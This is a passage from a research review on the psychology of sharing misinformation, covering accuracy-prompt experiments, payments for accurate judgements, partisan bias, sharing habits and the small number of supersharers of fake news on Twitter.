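Pit also found that people were more willing to share headlines that matched their attitudes to COVID-19 vaccination, and were worse at telling true from false among those headlines. The prompt changed neither tendency. In Pennycook and Rand's American data, by contrast, prompts improved discernment slightly more for headlines that favoured the participant's party. The two results could both hold, because attitudes to vaccines aren't the same as party loyalty and the analyses use different scales. But Pit's finding is a reason not to assume that a reminder about accuracy makes people impartial. After a prompt, someone who distrusts vaccines may share fewer false stories but still favour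 those that criticise vaccines as much as before.

A smaller replication by Gavin and colleagues, *Fighting the spread of COVID-19 misinformation* (2022), was less successful. It tested the prompt on 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan, 703 in India and 829 in the United States, and included claims about vaccines. The effect didn't replicate in Kyrgyzstan. In India and the United States, the prompt made people less willing to share some of the misinformation but not significantly more willing to share true information.

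An online atlas of replications classes both this study and the one by Roozenbeek and colleagues as "mixed". For India and the United States, whether that label fits depends on which result one expected. Research in 2020 found that accuracy prompts increased sharing of true headlines, but hardly any later study has found this. Later studies usually find that prompts reduce sharing of false headlines and change sharing of true ones little. The result in Kyrgyzstan is a more serious failure to replicate. The 16-country study suggests two possible reasons. People there may have believed the false headlines, or they may already have been about as careful in deciding what to share as in judging what was true. It is hard to say whether either applies without knowing how believable those headlines seemed in Kyrgyzstan.

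### Do prompts work on Republicans?

The longest argument about accuracy prompts has been over whether they work on American conservatives. The replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues illustrates how it could arise. The prompt improved discernment by 2.0 points among Democrats, which was statistically significant, and by 0.8 points among Republicans, which wasn't. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance (p = .28), but a reader who looked only at which effect was significant might conclude that prompts work only on Democrats.

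Comparing two groups takes far more data than measuring one overall effect. Suppose a study estimates the overall effect with a standard error of s, and half the participants belong to each party. Each party's effect then has a standard error of about 1.4s, because it comes from half as many people. The difference between the parties has a standard error of

√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s

Researchers need four times as many participants to measure the difference as precisely as they measured the overall effect. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, they need sixteen times as many to have the same chance of detecting it.

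In a 2022 letter to the editors of *Psychological Science* about Pennycook's earlier work, a group led by Sander van der Linden said that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" among Republicans. Pennycook objected that people would take this phrase to mean that prompts don't work for Republicans, according to *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024), a Cornell University account that quotes only him. If prompts didn't work for Republicans, that would be a serious practical problem, since much of the misinformation that researchers study in the United States is right-wing.

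The two sides then analysed the same data together, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Pennycook, Rand and Cameron Martel worked with van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel and Steve Rathje, and published the results in 2024 as *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They used 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. That is only 965 more than in Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis, so most of the data were probably the same.

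The teams still had to decide how to analyse the data. They could define a Republican as someone who prefers the party, calls themselves conservative, or voted for Trump. They could keep or drop inattentive participants, and include every kind of prompt or only the single-headline rating. The teams ran 70 models covering many combinations of these choices, an approach known as a multiverse analysis.

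Accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 models. In half of the models, the effect was significantly larger for Democrats.

Both teams could find support in these results. Before the analysis, van der Linden's side had named the single-headline rating as its critical test, and the effect was stronger among Democrats on that test. Pennycook's side had counted all the models as critical, and whether they showed a party difference depended on how the researchers defined a Republican, whom they excluded and which prompts they included. One team had mainly asked whether prompts work *less well* on Republicans, and the other whether they work on Republicans *at all*, and the answer to both can be yes.

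The phrase "little to no effect" is less well supported. "No effect" is hard to defend after 70 positive results, even though 70 analyses of the same people are much weaker evidence than 70 separate experiments. Whether the effect is "little" is a matter of judgement. Fleischman reports that prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. If Ben, Anna's Republican neighbour, would share 30 of every 100 false stories he sees, at those rates he would share one to four fewer after a prompt. A Democrat who started at the same level would share two to six fewer.

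How participants are recruited may also affect whether prompts appear to work differently by party. In Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis, prompts worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats on Mechanical Turk, but there was no detectable difference on the more representative panels. Republicans on Mechanical Turk were also unusual in being about as discerning as Democrats without a prompt, whereas Republicans on the other panels were less discerning than Democrats. This is a reason to give the representative panels more weight, and to doubt that the prompts' effect differs much by party among Americans in general.

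A survey of ordinary Republicans doesn't show that prompts work on the most committed partisans. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study by Pretus and others in which accuracy nudges had no effect on American conservatives or on far-right voters in Spain. The two findings can both be correct because they come from different groups, ordinary Republicans and people on the political extreme.

### Prompts in a simulated feed

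In 2024, researchers gave 1,387 Americans a simulated social media feed, which is closer to ordinary scrolling than a survey that asks about every headline. Participants could like, share or comment on a post, or scroll past it. False headlines made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts, depending on the version. The 12.5% version also included 30 harmless personal posts about things like holidays or items for sale. To imitate the rewards of social media, the researchers told participants to try to gain followers, and each participant's follower count changed during the task.

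Half of the participants first saw a message that combined an accuracy prompt with a social norm. They read that spreading misinformation is widely accepted to be wrong, and that over 80% of American adults think it is very important to share only accurate content. They were asked to consider accuracy and then to rate a false headline about a newborn named after an emoji.

The message improved sharing discernment. People who hadn't seen it had 1.44 times the odds of sharing a false headline, while both groups shared true headlines at about the same rate. The improvement was statistically significant in the feeds where 20% and 12.5% of posts were false. It just missed significance in the 50% feed, where the researchers had expected the message to work best, but the size of the improvement didn't differ significantly among the three feeds. The effect of prompts in earlier studies therefore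 doesn't seem to have resulted from showing equal numbers of true and false headlines.

The message had no detectable effect on which posts people liked. This could limit its value on platforms where likes also help posts spread.

It is unclear which part of the message produced the effect. The toolkit study suggests that norms do little by themselves, which would mean the accuracy prompt was mostly responsible. But this message also told people that spreading misinformation is wrong, just before a task in which researchers could see everything they shared, so some participants may have held back to avoid looking bad. An earlier feed experiment tested accuracy prompts without this moral message, using 48 personal or political posts, 12 true headlines and 12 false ones. Sharing discernment improved slightly, but the separate changes in true and false sharing were too small to be sure that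 either was real.

Even 12.5% is more misinformation than most people see online. In the two feeds with less misinformation, the message's effect on false sharing appeared to be fading by the end, though the study was too small to test this well.

Some researchers hope to simulate the participants as well as the feed. Toubia (2025) describes "digital twins", which are large language models given detailed information about a real person so that they can imitate that person's answers. If twins responded to prompts as people do, researchers could screen hundreds of wordings cheaply. However, Toubia notes earlier findings that language models often reproduce human opinions poorly and tend to overestimate experimental effects. Both are serious problems when the true effect is around 3 points. Twins could also closely match people's usual willingness to share and still exaggerate how much a prompt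 changes it, so a useful test has to compare the change in people with the change in their twins.

### When a prompt makes people share less of everything

Wang, Jin and Li (2025), in *Good news or bad news*, tested a more specific prompt on Chinese high school students. They had found that students were more willing to share cheerful headlines than gloomy ones, whether or not the headlines were true. So they told 40 students that false information is sometimes especially positive and appealing, and asked them to examine such content carefully before sharing it. Each student rated ten cheerful headlines before reading this message and ten afterwards.

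On a six-point scale, willingness to share false headlines fell from 3.85 to 3.29, and willingness to share true ones fell from 3.80 to 3.44. The students became more cautious in general, but their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, measured by d′, hardly changed. This isn't surprising, since every headline was positive and the message had just told them to be suspicious of positive news.

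Wang and colleagues call the prompt effective and consider the drop in sharing of true headlines acceptable. Their study can't establish either claim. It had no separate control group, so students might have become less willing to share because the second set of headlines bored them. With only 40 students, it could also have missed a real gain in discernment. The gap in willingness to share between true and false headlines grew by 0.2 on the six-point scale, or about 4 points out of 100. That is as large as the average improvement in Pennycook and Rand's 20 experiments, but in a sample this small it could be chance.

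### The verdict of the APA statement

In their consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues describe the replicability of accuracy nudges as "somewhat mixed". They accept that nudges improve sharing discernment overall, but say the effect is small and doesn't appear in every study. They add that people may respond less to nudges the more often they see them, and that nudges may do little against persuasive misinformation or for people who often believe false claims.

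The individual studies have had mixed results, as one should expect if the effect is real but small. If the true effect in Roozenbeek and colleagues' replication was 1.5 points, as their full sample suggests, a study as precise as their first stage would find a significant effect less than a third of the time. Several failures in a row would therefore be only weak evidence that prompts don't work, though they would be some evidence that any effect is small.

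The statement's authors include van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Van Bavel, but not Pennycook or Rand. The first three have all published work critical of prompts or of the theory behind them. The statement cites the study that found no effect among conservatives in its section on nudges, but it doesn't mention the adversarial collaboration, which included van der Linden and Van Bavel and found an improvement among Republicans in every model.

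## Experiments that change the rewards for accuracy and social approval

An accuracy prompt makes people more likely to think of accuracy, while a payment should make them care more about it once they do. If Anna misjudges stories about Republicans because she enjoys thinking badly of them, a large enough payment should change her answers. It shouldn't help much if she simply knows too little, because being paid doesn't give her any information about which stories are true.

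Random assignment also evens out prior beliefs between the paid and unpaid groups. But besides changing people's motives, a payment draws their attention to accuracy, gives them a reason to work harder, and may tempt them to say what the person paying wants to hear.

### A dollar for spotting true news

Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 headlines, including the chef story. Half were true and half false, and both the true and the false headlines were split evenly between those that suited each party. Participants in the payment group earned a dollar if they got at least 15 right according to fact-checkers, or 50 cents if they got 13 or 14 right. Unpaid participants averaged only 10.0 to 10.4 correct answers, so earning anything was unlikely for many people.

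In the first experiment, with 462 people, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0. It also reduced partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines people called true from their own side minus the number they called true from the other side. This difference fell by 31%, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31.

The second experiment, with 998 people, added a reward for social judgement. Some participants could earn up to a dollar by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. Others could earn both bonuses. The table shows the average number of correct accuracy judgements out of 16.

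| | No payment for accuracy | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No task about likes | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Payment for predicting likes | 9.8 | 10.4 |

Across both columns, predicting likes lowered people's scores by about 0.4 of a correct answer, too large a drop to put down to chance. But the effect was clear only among people who were also paid for accuracy. Among those who weren't, the drop from 10.0 to 9.8 could easily be chance.

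This is weaker evidence about social motives than it first appears, because nobody earned anything by calling a politically convenient headline true. Participants could predict their party's reaction and then judge the headline on its merits without losing any money. The extra question may simply have distracted them, as questions about sharing did in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues. A group that predicted likes without payment would have helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the distraction.

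The third experiment used 921 people who matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Half saw the headlines without the names of the news outlets. Payment reduced partisan bias by about a third in both halves. It raised the average score from 10.3 to 10.8 when people could see the outlet and from 10.0 to 10.2 when they couldn't, but the difference between those gains could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 2,560 people to test that difference properly.

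In the fourth experiment, with 983 people, one group was offered no money but read a message saying that most people value accuracy, that sharing falsehoods damages a person's reputation, and that they would see their score. This group correctly rated 44% of the true headlines from the other side as true, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the payment group. The message's effects on the overall score and on partisan bias were about half the size of the payment's and could be due to chance.

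### More belief in unwelcome truths

The payment and control groups from all four experiments had 2,092 people combined. This table shows how often they called each kind of headline true.

| Headlines | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| True, other side | 37.4% | 51.7% |
| True, own side | 61.9% | 66.9% |
| False, other side | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| False, own side | 32.3% | 31.3% |

Payment mainly made people more willing to believe true news from the other side (d = 0.47, a medium-sized effect). It had no clear effect on belief in false news, and didn't significantly reduce belief in any single false headline. So it didn't make people noticeably more suspicious of falsehoods that flattered their own side, the kind of misinformation most people worry about.

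Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives rough estimates of the changes. The gap between people's thresholds for the two sides' headlines falls from about 0.66 to 0.46, and their sensitivity, d′, rises by about 0.2 for each side's headlines. Payment therefore seems to have made people less partisan and slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed 52% of the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals, but this figure compares paid conservatives with *unpaid* liberals. Unpaid liberals got 10.9 headlines right, unpaid conservatives 9.3, and paid conservatives 10.1. Payment helped liberals too, and the published effect sizes imply that paid liberals would score about 11.4. Paying both groups would therefore reduce the gap from 1.7 headlines to about 1.3, or by roughly a fifth. Payment may help conservatives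 more than liberals, but the difference in its effect on overall accuracy could be due to chance.

### What the reviewers objected to

The journal published the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies as *Peer Review Information*. One anonymous reviewer thought that partisans often know what they are "supposed" to say but refuse to say it. The reviewer noted that more Americans endorse a statement about evolution when the question asks what is true "according to scientists". On this view, payment gets people to report what fact-checkers think but doesn't change their own beliefs.

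The researchers had asked participants about this directly. Only 2.6% of those paid for accuracy admitted answering against their beliefs to get the money. Of those not paid for accuracy, 4.5% admitted calling a headline true or false because they liked or disliked it. The reviewer was unconvinced, since people who answer insincerely may not admit it.

The researchers added the fourth experiment partly in response to this objection. People in the message group earned no money for agreeing with fact-checkers, but they too became more willing to believe true news from the other side. This helps answer the objection, but the message warned about reputations and promised a score, so people still had a reason to give the expected answer.

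Another reviewer, Alexander Bor, asked why partisanship looked so much more important here than in Pennycook and Rand's work. Part of the reason is that the two groups measured partisan bias differently, the issue Gawronski raised. Rathje and colleagues reanalysed their data using Pennycook and Rand's measure, which compares how well people tell true from false news for each side. On this measure, unpaid participants did slightly better with their own side's news (d = 0.12), and payment removed the difference.

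Payment's pooled effect on sharing discernment was small (d = 0.10) and inconsistent between experiments. Bor suggested that this was because everyone had rated each headline's accuracy just before the sharing question, so even the control group had, in effect, received an accuracy prompt.

### Cheering for one's party in a survey

Political scientists had earlier used payments to study a related question, whether people believe the partisan answers they give in surveys. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed their answers, or they may have been showing support for their party, which researchers call expressive responding.

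Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, set out a simple model of the choice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. The value of giving an answer is

value = (1 + I) × p + c

where p is the chance, in the respondent's opinion, that the answer is correct, and I is the payment for being correct. The pleasure of cheering, c, counts only for the flattering answer. The 1 stands for the satisfaction of being honest.

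Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that the flattering answer is right, and giving that answer is worth an extra c = 0.7 to her. Without payment, the flattering answer is worth 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 to her and the other answer 0.8, so she gives the flattering one. A payment of I = 1 for a correct answer doubles the value of being right. The flattering answer is then worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and the other 1.6, so she gives the answer she thinks is more likely to be right.

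If she has no idea which answer is right, both have a p of 0.5 and she expects to earn the same from either. The pleasure of cheering then determines her answer, however large the payment is. A partisan gap that survives payment could therefore come from people who know they don't know the answer, rather than from sincere disagreement.

Bullock and colleagues tested the model twice. In 2008, they asked 419 Democrats and Republicans about topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. For each correct answer, some participants earned an entry worth perhaps 17 cents in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Even this small incentive reduced the average gap between the parties' answers by 55%.

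In 2012, they ran a second experiment with 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, offering between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer. One group could also earn a fifth to a third as much for saying "don't know". The table shows the gap between the parties as a percentage of the answer scale.

| | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|
| No payment for correct answers | 14.5% |
| Payment for correct answers | 5.8% |
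| Payment for correct answers and for "don't know" | 2.8% |

In the last group, 48% of answers were "don't know". The researchers conclude that much of the remaining gap came from people who had no real opinion and backed their party by default.

But part of that final drop comes from how they scored the answers. They gave every "don't know" the same value for both parties, so those answers could not add to the gap. If 48% of people had said "don't know" regardless of their opinions, the gap would have fallen from 5.8% to about 3.0%, almost exactly what happened. Some people who said "don't know" may have had a weak but sincere belief that favoured their party, and preferred a few guaranteed cents to a gamble.

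### A polite request instead of money

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar experiments on national samples in 2004 and 2008, with ten questions about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They measured bias as how often people made errors that suited their party minus how often they made errors that didn't. Paying one or two dollars per correct answer reduced this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. The estimate of this 5.4-point fall is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

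In 2008, another group received no payment. An on-screen message told them that the questions had right and wrong answers, asked them to be as accurate as possible, and promised to show them their score. This worked as well as money:

| 2008 survey | Errors that suited own party | Correct | Errors that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Request to be accurate | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
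| Payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The request made people less biased but hardly more accurate, because they made fewer errors in their party's favour but more in the other direction. Perhaps they realised that "my party is in power, so things must be good" was a poor way to guess, but had no better one. Motivation can only help people give answers that they know or can work out. In line with this, incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics, but not among those who knew little.

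In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues also mentioned President Bush in every question for a randomly chosen half of the participants. This appeared to halve the effect of the incentives, although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, small rewards for accuracy may have less effect where politics is most obvious, as on a partisan's social media feed.

### Does payment change belief, effort or only the answer?

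If payment only stops expressive responding, people already hold the less partisan belief and the money gets them to admit it. Payment should then work best on well-informed people, because they are the most likely to know the right answer already. Prior and colleagues found that it did. Payment should also make people's answers less useful for predicting their votes, because it removes the partisan cheering that links the two. Bullock and colleagues found this in their first experiment, where a typical shift towards more pro-Democratic answers was associated with a 22-point rise in support for Barack Obama among unpaid participants, but only a 13-point rise among paid ones.

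If payment increases effort, people should take longer and do better on questions that they can reason about. Rathje and colleagues found that paid participants spent 16.3 seconds on each headline, compared with 14.4 for unpaid participants, which suggests a little more effort. But thinking more carefully should also lead people to reject more false headlines, as it did in Bago and colleagues' experiments on deliberation, and paid participants didn't reject more of them than unpaid participants did.

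That pattern is easier to explain if people were guessing what fact-checkers would say. Someone who sees a report from a well-known newspaper that she distrusts might call it true to earn a dollar. She already expects fact-checkers to call an absurd story from an unknown website false, so payment doesn't change her answer. If people were guessing in this way, payment should do less when they can't see the outlet. In the third experiment, payment did improve overall accuracy less when the outlets' names were hidden, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real. Payment reduced partisan bias just as much with the names hidden, though.

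The remaining possibility is that payment changes what people sincerely believe, at least temporarily. According to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people who want the truth search their memories more evenly and may reach a different conclusion. If so, the new belief should outlast the payment. Researchers could test this by paying half of the participants for accurate answers, then asking everyone about the same headlines in private a week later, with the same small bet on each answer. If the money had changed only the first answers, the two groups should answer alike the second time. None of these studies ran this test.

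The best explanation probably depends on the question. People may well have known whether the economy had grown, so expressive responding could explain much of the partisan gap in the economic surveys. Most people reading an unfamiliar headline don't already know whether it is true, so guessing and effort may matter more. Payment also reduced the partisan gap less for headlines, by about 30% compared with roughly half or more in the economic surveys, although the payments and the measures differed too.

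All of these studies show that unpaid survey answers exaggerate how far partisans disagree about facts. But the disagreement that remains when people are paid for correct answers isn't necessarily sincere, because some people would give up a dollar to support their party and others don't know enough to answer correctly.

### Asking people to be accurate or loyal

A researcher can also change people's goals by telling them what they will have to justify. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook did this in a 2014 survey experiment about an American energy law. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design. Some participants learned that they would later have to explain why they supported their party, which encouraged loyalty. Others learned that they would have to explain their opinion of the law, which encouraged accuracy. A third group received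 neither instruction.

Compared with the control group, people who expected to explain their party loyalty moved towards their party's position, while people who expected to explain their opinion did not. This suggests that a goal can change how much people rely on their party, even without payment. However, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should support a law, the experiment can show that people followed their party less, but not that they became more accurate.

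Pate and colleagues repeated this experiment and three similar ones with ten large language models in place of people, giving the models the same information, instructions and questions that the original participants received. Researchers increasingly use such models to predict survey results, and the "digital twins" that Toubia describes would depend on the models responding to motives as people do.

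The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. In the study of the energy law, the models that answered often enough matched the direction of the human results in 36% to 71% of conditions. Across the four studies, no model's answers correlated strongly with people's. Many models declined to give opinions, and only three answered often enough to include in all four comparisons.

Matching people's answers was a hard test for the models. Most had no political identity, so asking them to justify a party affiliation was unlikely to make them answer like loyal partisans. In one of the four studies, the researchers also gave some models the demographic details of human participants, but the models' answers still didn't match the participants'. All ten models were small or fairly old, so the result may not hold for the strongest models available by late 2026. For now, the mismatch is a reason not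 to use a model's answers to estimate how a reward or instruction would change people's answers.

### Rewards for getting attention

Most of these experiments rewarded people for their judgement, but social media mainly rewards them for posting things that other people enjoy. The second experiment by Rathje and colleagues gives some idea of how that affects sharing. People who predicted their party's reaction to each headline became more willing to share headlines that suited their side, by 0.18 points on a six-point scale. The increase occurred for both true and false headlines, even when people were also paid for accuracy.

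In *Beyond belief*, Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer (2023) changed the social reward for sharing by controlling how much engagement each kind of post received on a simulated platform. Participants shared posts over several rounds. When conspiracy theories attracted more engagement than factual news, people shared more conspiracy theories. Ren and colleagues argue that people will share such theories to get a reaction, even when they don't believe them.

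This experiment is more direct evidence for social motives than data on which posts do well on Twitter, because the researchers decided what to reward. But someone who sees a claim attract likes might also decide that it is more plausible than she thought, or that the game is about collecting likes. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to engagement than it is of how much they would sacrifice for it among friends.

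In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) tested whether rewards could also discourage false posts. In six experiments with 951 participants, they added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike". People can like a false story because it is funny, but they have less reason to say they trust it. When reacting to posts, participants distinguished true from false better with the new buttons than with the old ones.

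The researchers then let other participants share posts and receive these reactions. People who received "trust" and "distrust" showed better sharing discernment than people who received likes and dislikes, or no reactions. In a drift-diffusion analysis, these participants appeared to give more weight to the evidence that separated true posts from false ones. In the experiment described earlier, by contrast, anger made people act on less evidence.

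The buttons reward accuracy only if the people pressing them can recognise it. Anna's friends might press "trust" on the chef story because they dislike Trump, and organised groups could press "distrust" on true reports that embarrass them. Partisans already accept their own side's news more readily, so on a divided platform the new buttons could reward loyalty as well.

### Sharing out of habit

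Ceylan, Anderson and Wood propose that rewards can affect sharing long after people have stopped thinking about them. When someone repeatedly gets likes for posting stories, sharing becomes a habit, meaning a learned response to a cue. Seeing a familiar kind of post is then enough to make her share it, even if she no longer wants the likes and isn't defending her party. Because she doesn't weigh the consequences, she may share a false story as readily as a true one.

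The four studies had 2,476 participants in total. In one, people with strong sharing habits shared an estimated 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, while people with weak habits shared about 15% of true headlines and 6% of false ones. Across the studies, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. Habitual sharers also shared stories that conflicted with their politics, which is hard to explain by partisan motives alone.

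In another study, some participants earned points for sharing accurate headlines and others for sharing false ones. Those rewarded for accuracy went on sharing more accurately after the rewards stopped. The habit account predicts this kind of lasting effect, although a short training session can't show how years of receiving likes affect sharing. Participants may also have kept following what they took to be the rules of the task.

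Defenders of the inattention-based account can reply that people who share automatically aren't thinking about accuracy, so habit might be a cause of inattention rather than an alternative to it. The accounts differ most clearly over remedies. A reminder should help if people merely forget about accuracy, but it should do little for the most habitual sharers if a cue triggers sharing before they consider anything. In that case, a platform would have to change its cues or rewards.

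The evidence that habit *causes* false sharing is also weaker than the large differences make it seem. Nobody assigned people to have strong habits, and those who often share news may enjoy sharing more or care less about accuracy. People who share a lot can be expected to share more false news too, so the gap between their sharing of true and false headlines is more informative. That gap was about 5 points for people with strong habits and 9 points for people with weak ones. Both gaps are small, and Transparent Replications has raised doubts about the statistics in this research, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

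### Hostility against an accuracy prompt

Hostility to the other party can also make a false story rewarding to share, because the story hurts people the sharer dislikes. *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, by Calianos, Seo and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the Dartmouth College experiment that compared this motive with inattention.

Participants played two rounds of a game in which they were told that a member of the other party would decide how much money to give them. The other player didn't exist. Half of the participants received $8 in each round and half received nothing, and all were told that their party had influenced the decision. Half of each group then rated the accuracy of one headline, as in the usual prompt. Finally, all participants said how likely they would be to share each of 12 political headlines. The researchers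 later dropped one headline because they couldn't tell whether it counted as false.

The analysis covered 785 people who shared political content on social media. The prompt raised sharing discernment by 0.14 on the six-point scale, or about 3 points out of 100. The friendlier game changed discernment by −0.01 and did not measurably reduce people's willingness to share false news.

The researchers conclude that the role of hostility may be overstated, but the two treatments weren't equally strong. The game changed the gap in people's feelings towards the two parties by only about 5 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. In an earlier study, a longer version of the same game moved feelings towards ordinary partisans by 14 points. The 95% confidence interval for the game's effect on discernment runs from about −0.14 to 0.12, so the data don't exclude a benefit nearly as large as the prompt's.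 The difference between the two effects could also be due to chance (p ≈ .10).

The result for the prompt is fragile too. It was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the broader sample they had planned to analyse, which included people who never share political news. The researchers reasonably argue that these people were only imagining what they would do, but they chose the narrower sample after registering their plan.

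Calianos and colleagues also measured "need for chaos", a wish to see the political system torn down. The prompt raised discernment by 0.32 among people low in this trait and had no measurable effect among those high in it. This pattern would be expected if some people share falsehoods because they want disruption and don't care about accuracy. But this difference, too, was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it also lost significance when the researchers removed two headlines that were misleading rather than plainly false.

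## Observations of who shares false news on real platforms

Most people on social media share little or no false news, so a theory of why people share it mainly has to explain the behavior of a small minority. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched American voter records to 16,442 active Twitter accounts and collected the political links those accounts posted from August to early December 2016. About 6.7% of the links led to fake news sources, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. Only 6% of the people who shared political links shared any from such sites, and 0.1% of the panel, or about 16 accounts, posted 79.8% of the links to these sites.

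Sixteen accounts are too few to show much about what such people are like. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied a much larger panel of 664,391 voters during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 people (0.3%), whom they call supersharers, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The table gives daily averages, with the last column calculated from the other two.

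| | Political links | Links to fake news sites | Fake news sites as a share of political links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersharers | 15.9 | 2.8 | 18% |
| Heaviest sharers of other political news | 5.0 | 0.1 | about 2% |
| Whole panel | 0.3 | 0.01 | about 3% |

These figures imply that everyone except the supersharers averaged about one link to a fake news site every fifteen months. Supersharers also shared fake news out of proportion to their overall political sharing. They posted about three times as many political links as the heaviest sharers of other political news, but well over ten times as many links to fake news sites.

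The supersharers' average age was 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% appeared to be bots. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, apparently posted by hand. Constant retweeting fits the habit account, but a committed activist might do the same. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say they don't know whether supersharers are activists, spread falsehoods unintentionally, or mean to mislead.

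Some of the biggest spreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter are professionals, including pundits with large followings and low-credibility media outlets (*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, 2024). These accounts may be after money or attention. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that low-credibility accounts got more interactions per follower than credible ones on every platform it measured except LinkedIn. Science Feedback also asked platforms in January 2026 for data on how such accounts earn money, but had received no reply when it published the report.

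Other recent studies also find that only a minority of users share false news, though the sharing is not always as concentrated. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) classified 8% of the Twitter users in its pandemic data as "creators" of misleading content, because such content made up at least a fifth of their tweets. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) reports that a small number of content creators spread a disproportionate amount of misinformation.

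*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) found that 31,760 of 3.7 million Twitter accounts in France, or 0.9%, had shared fake news over two years, averaging fewer than three items each. More accounts shared fake news, and each shared less of it, than in a simulation where every tweet had the same chance of containing fake news, whoever posted it. Very active accounts therefore can't fully explain the sharing of fake news in France.

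The concentration of false news sharing among a few users also limits what an accuracy prompt could achieve. If a prompt cut false news sharing by 10% among ordinary American users but had no effect on supersharers, the total would fall by only 2%. The survey experiments provide little evidence about how supersharers would respond, because a survey of 1,000 people from the 2020 panel would include about three of them.

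### Linking survey answers to Twitter accounts

The best-known attempt to explain sharing on real platforms is *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021). In the winter of 2018–19, the polling company YouGov recruited about 2,300 American Twitter users, who answered questions about their party, their feelings towards both parties, their political knowledge and their tendency to think analytically. They also let the researchers collect their tweets. Of 2.7 million tweets, 85,344 linked to national news sites, and 3,269 of those links went to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

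The researchers compared three explanations:

- **Ignorance:** people want to share the truth but know too little, don't reflect or aren't paying attention. Those with low scores for knowledge and reflection should then share the most fake news.
- **Disruption:** people want to upset the political and social order.
- **Partisan polarization:** people share whatever helps their side or hurts the other, even if they suspect it is false. Dislike of the other party should then predict sharing.

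Dislike of the other party strongly predicted sharing fake news, especially among Republicans. Knowledge and reflection were largely unrelated to sharing it. The study found some support for the disruption explanation. Dislike of the other party also predicted how much people shared from mainstream outlets, so Osmundsen and colleagues see fake news sharing as an extreme form of ordinary partisan behaviour.

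Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats, and the researchers considered two reasons. Republicans might care less about editorial standards, or they might have had fewer mainstream stories that suited them. To test these explanations, the researchers measured the tone of more than 500,000 front-page headlines from news sites. Centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were about equally negative about both. Only pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently more negative about Democrats.

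Three of the researchers conclude in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* that Republicans looking for stories to use against Democrats had to turn to more extreme sources, while Democrats could find what they wanted in the mainstream press. They add that the difference in tone may reflect unusual events during Trump's presidency rather than media bias.

If they are right, the party gap in sharing false news doesn't show that Democrats value accuracy more. Democrats may have had to give up less accuracy to attack their opponents. But the supply of reliable attacks can't fully explain what Republicans shared, because someone who cared enough about accuracy would have shared fewer attacks rather than share unreliable ones.

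### Hostility, or something that comes with it?

The study is stronger evidence against ignorance as an explanation for sharing false news than against inattention. Tests of knowledge and reflection measure fairly stable traits, not whether a person was thinking about accuracy when she retweeted a story. Anna could do well on both tests and still forget to ask whether the chef story was true. In *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand also found little relationship between reflection and sharing discernment for political headlines.

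Hostility could even lead people to share false news through inattention. If someone who hates the other party always thinks first about how a story would hurt it, she has less attention left for the story's accuracy, according to Pennycook and colleagues' model of limited attention. A prompt to consider accuracy might still change her behaviour, even though a study like this one would classify her as a hostile partisan.

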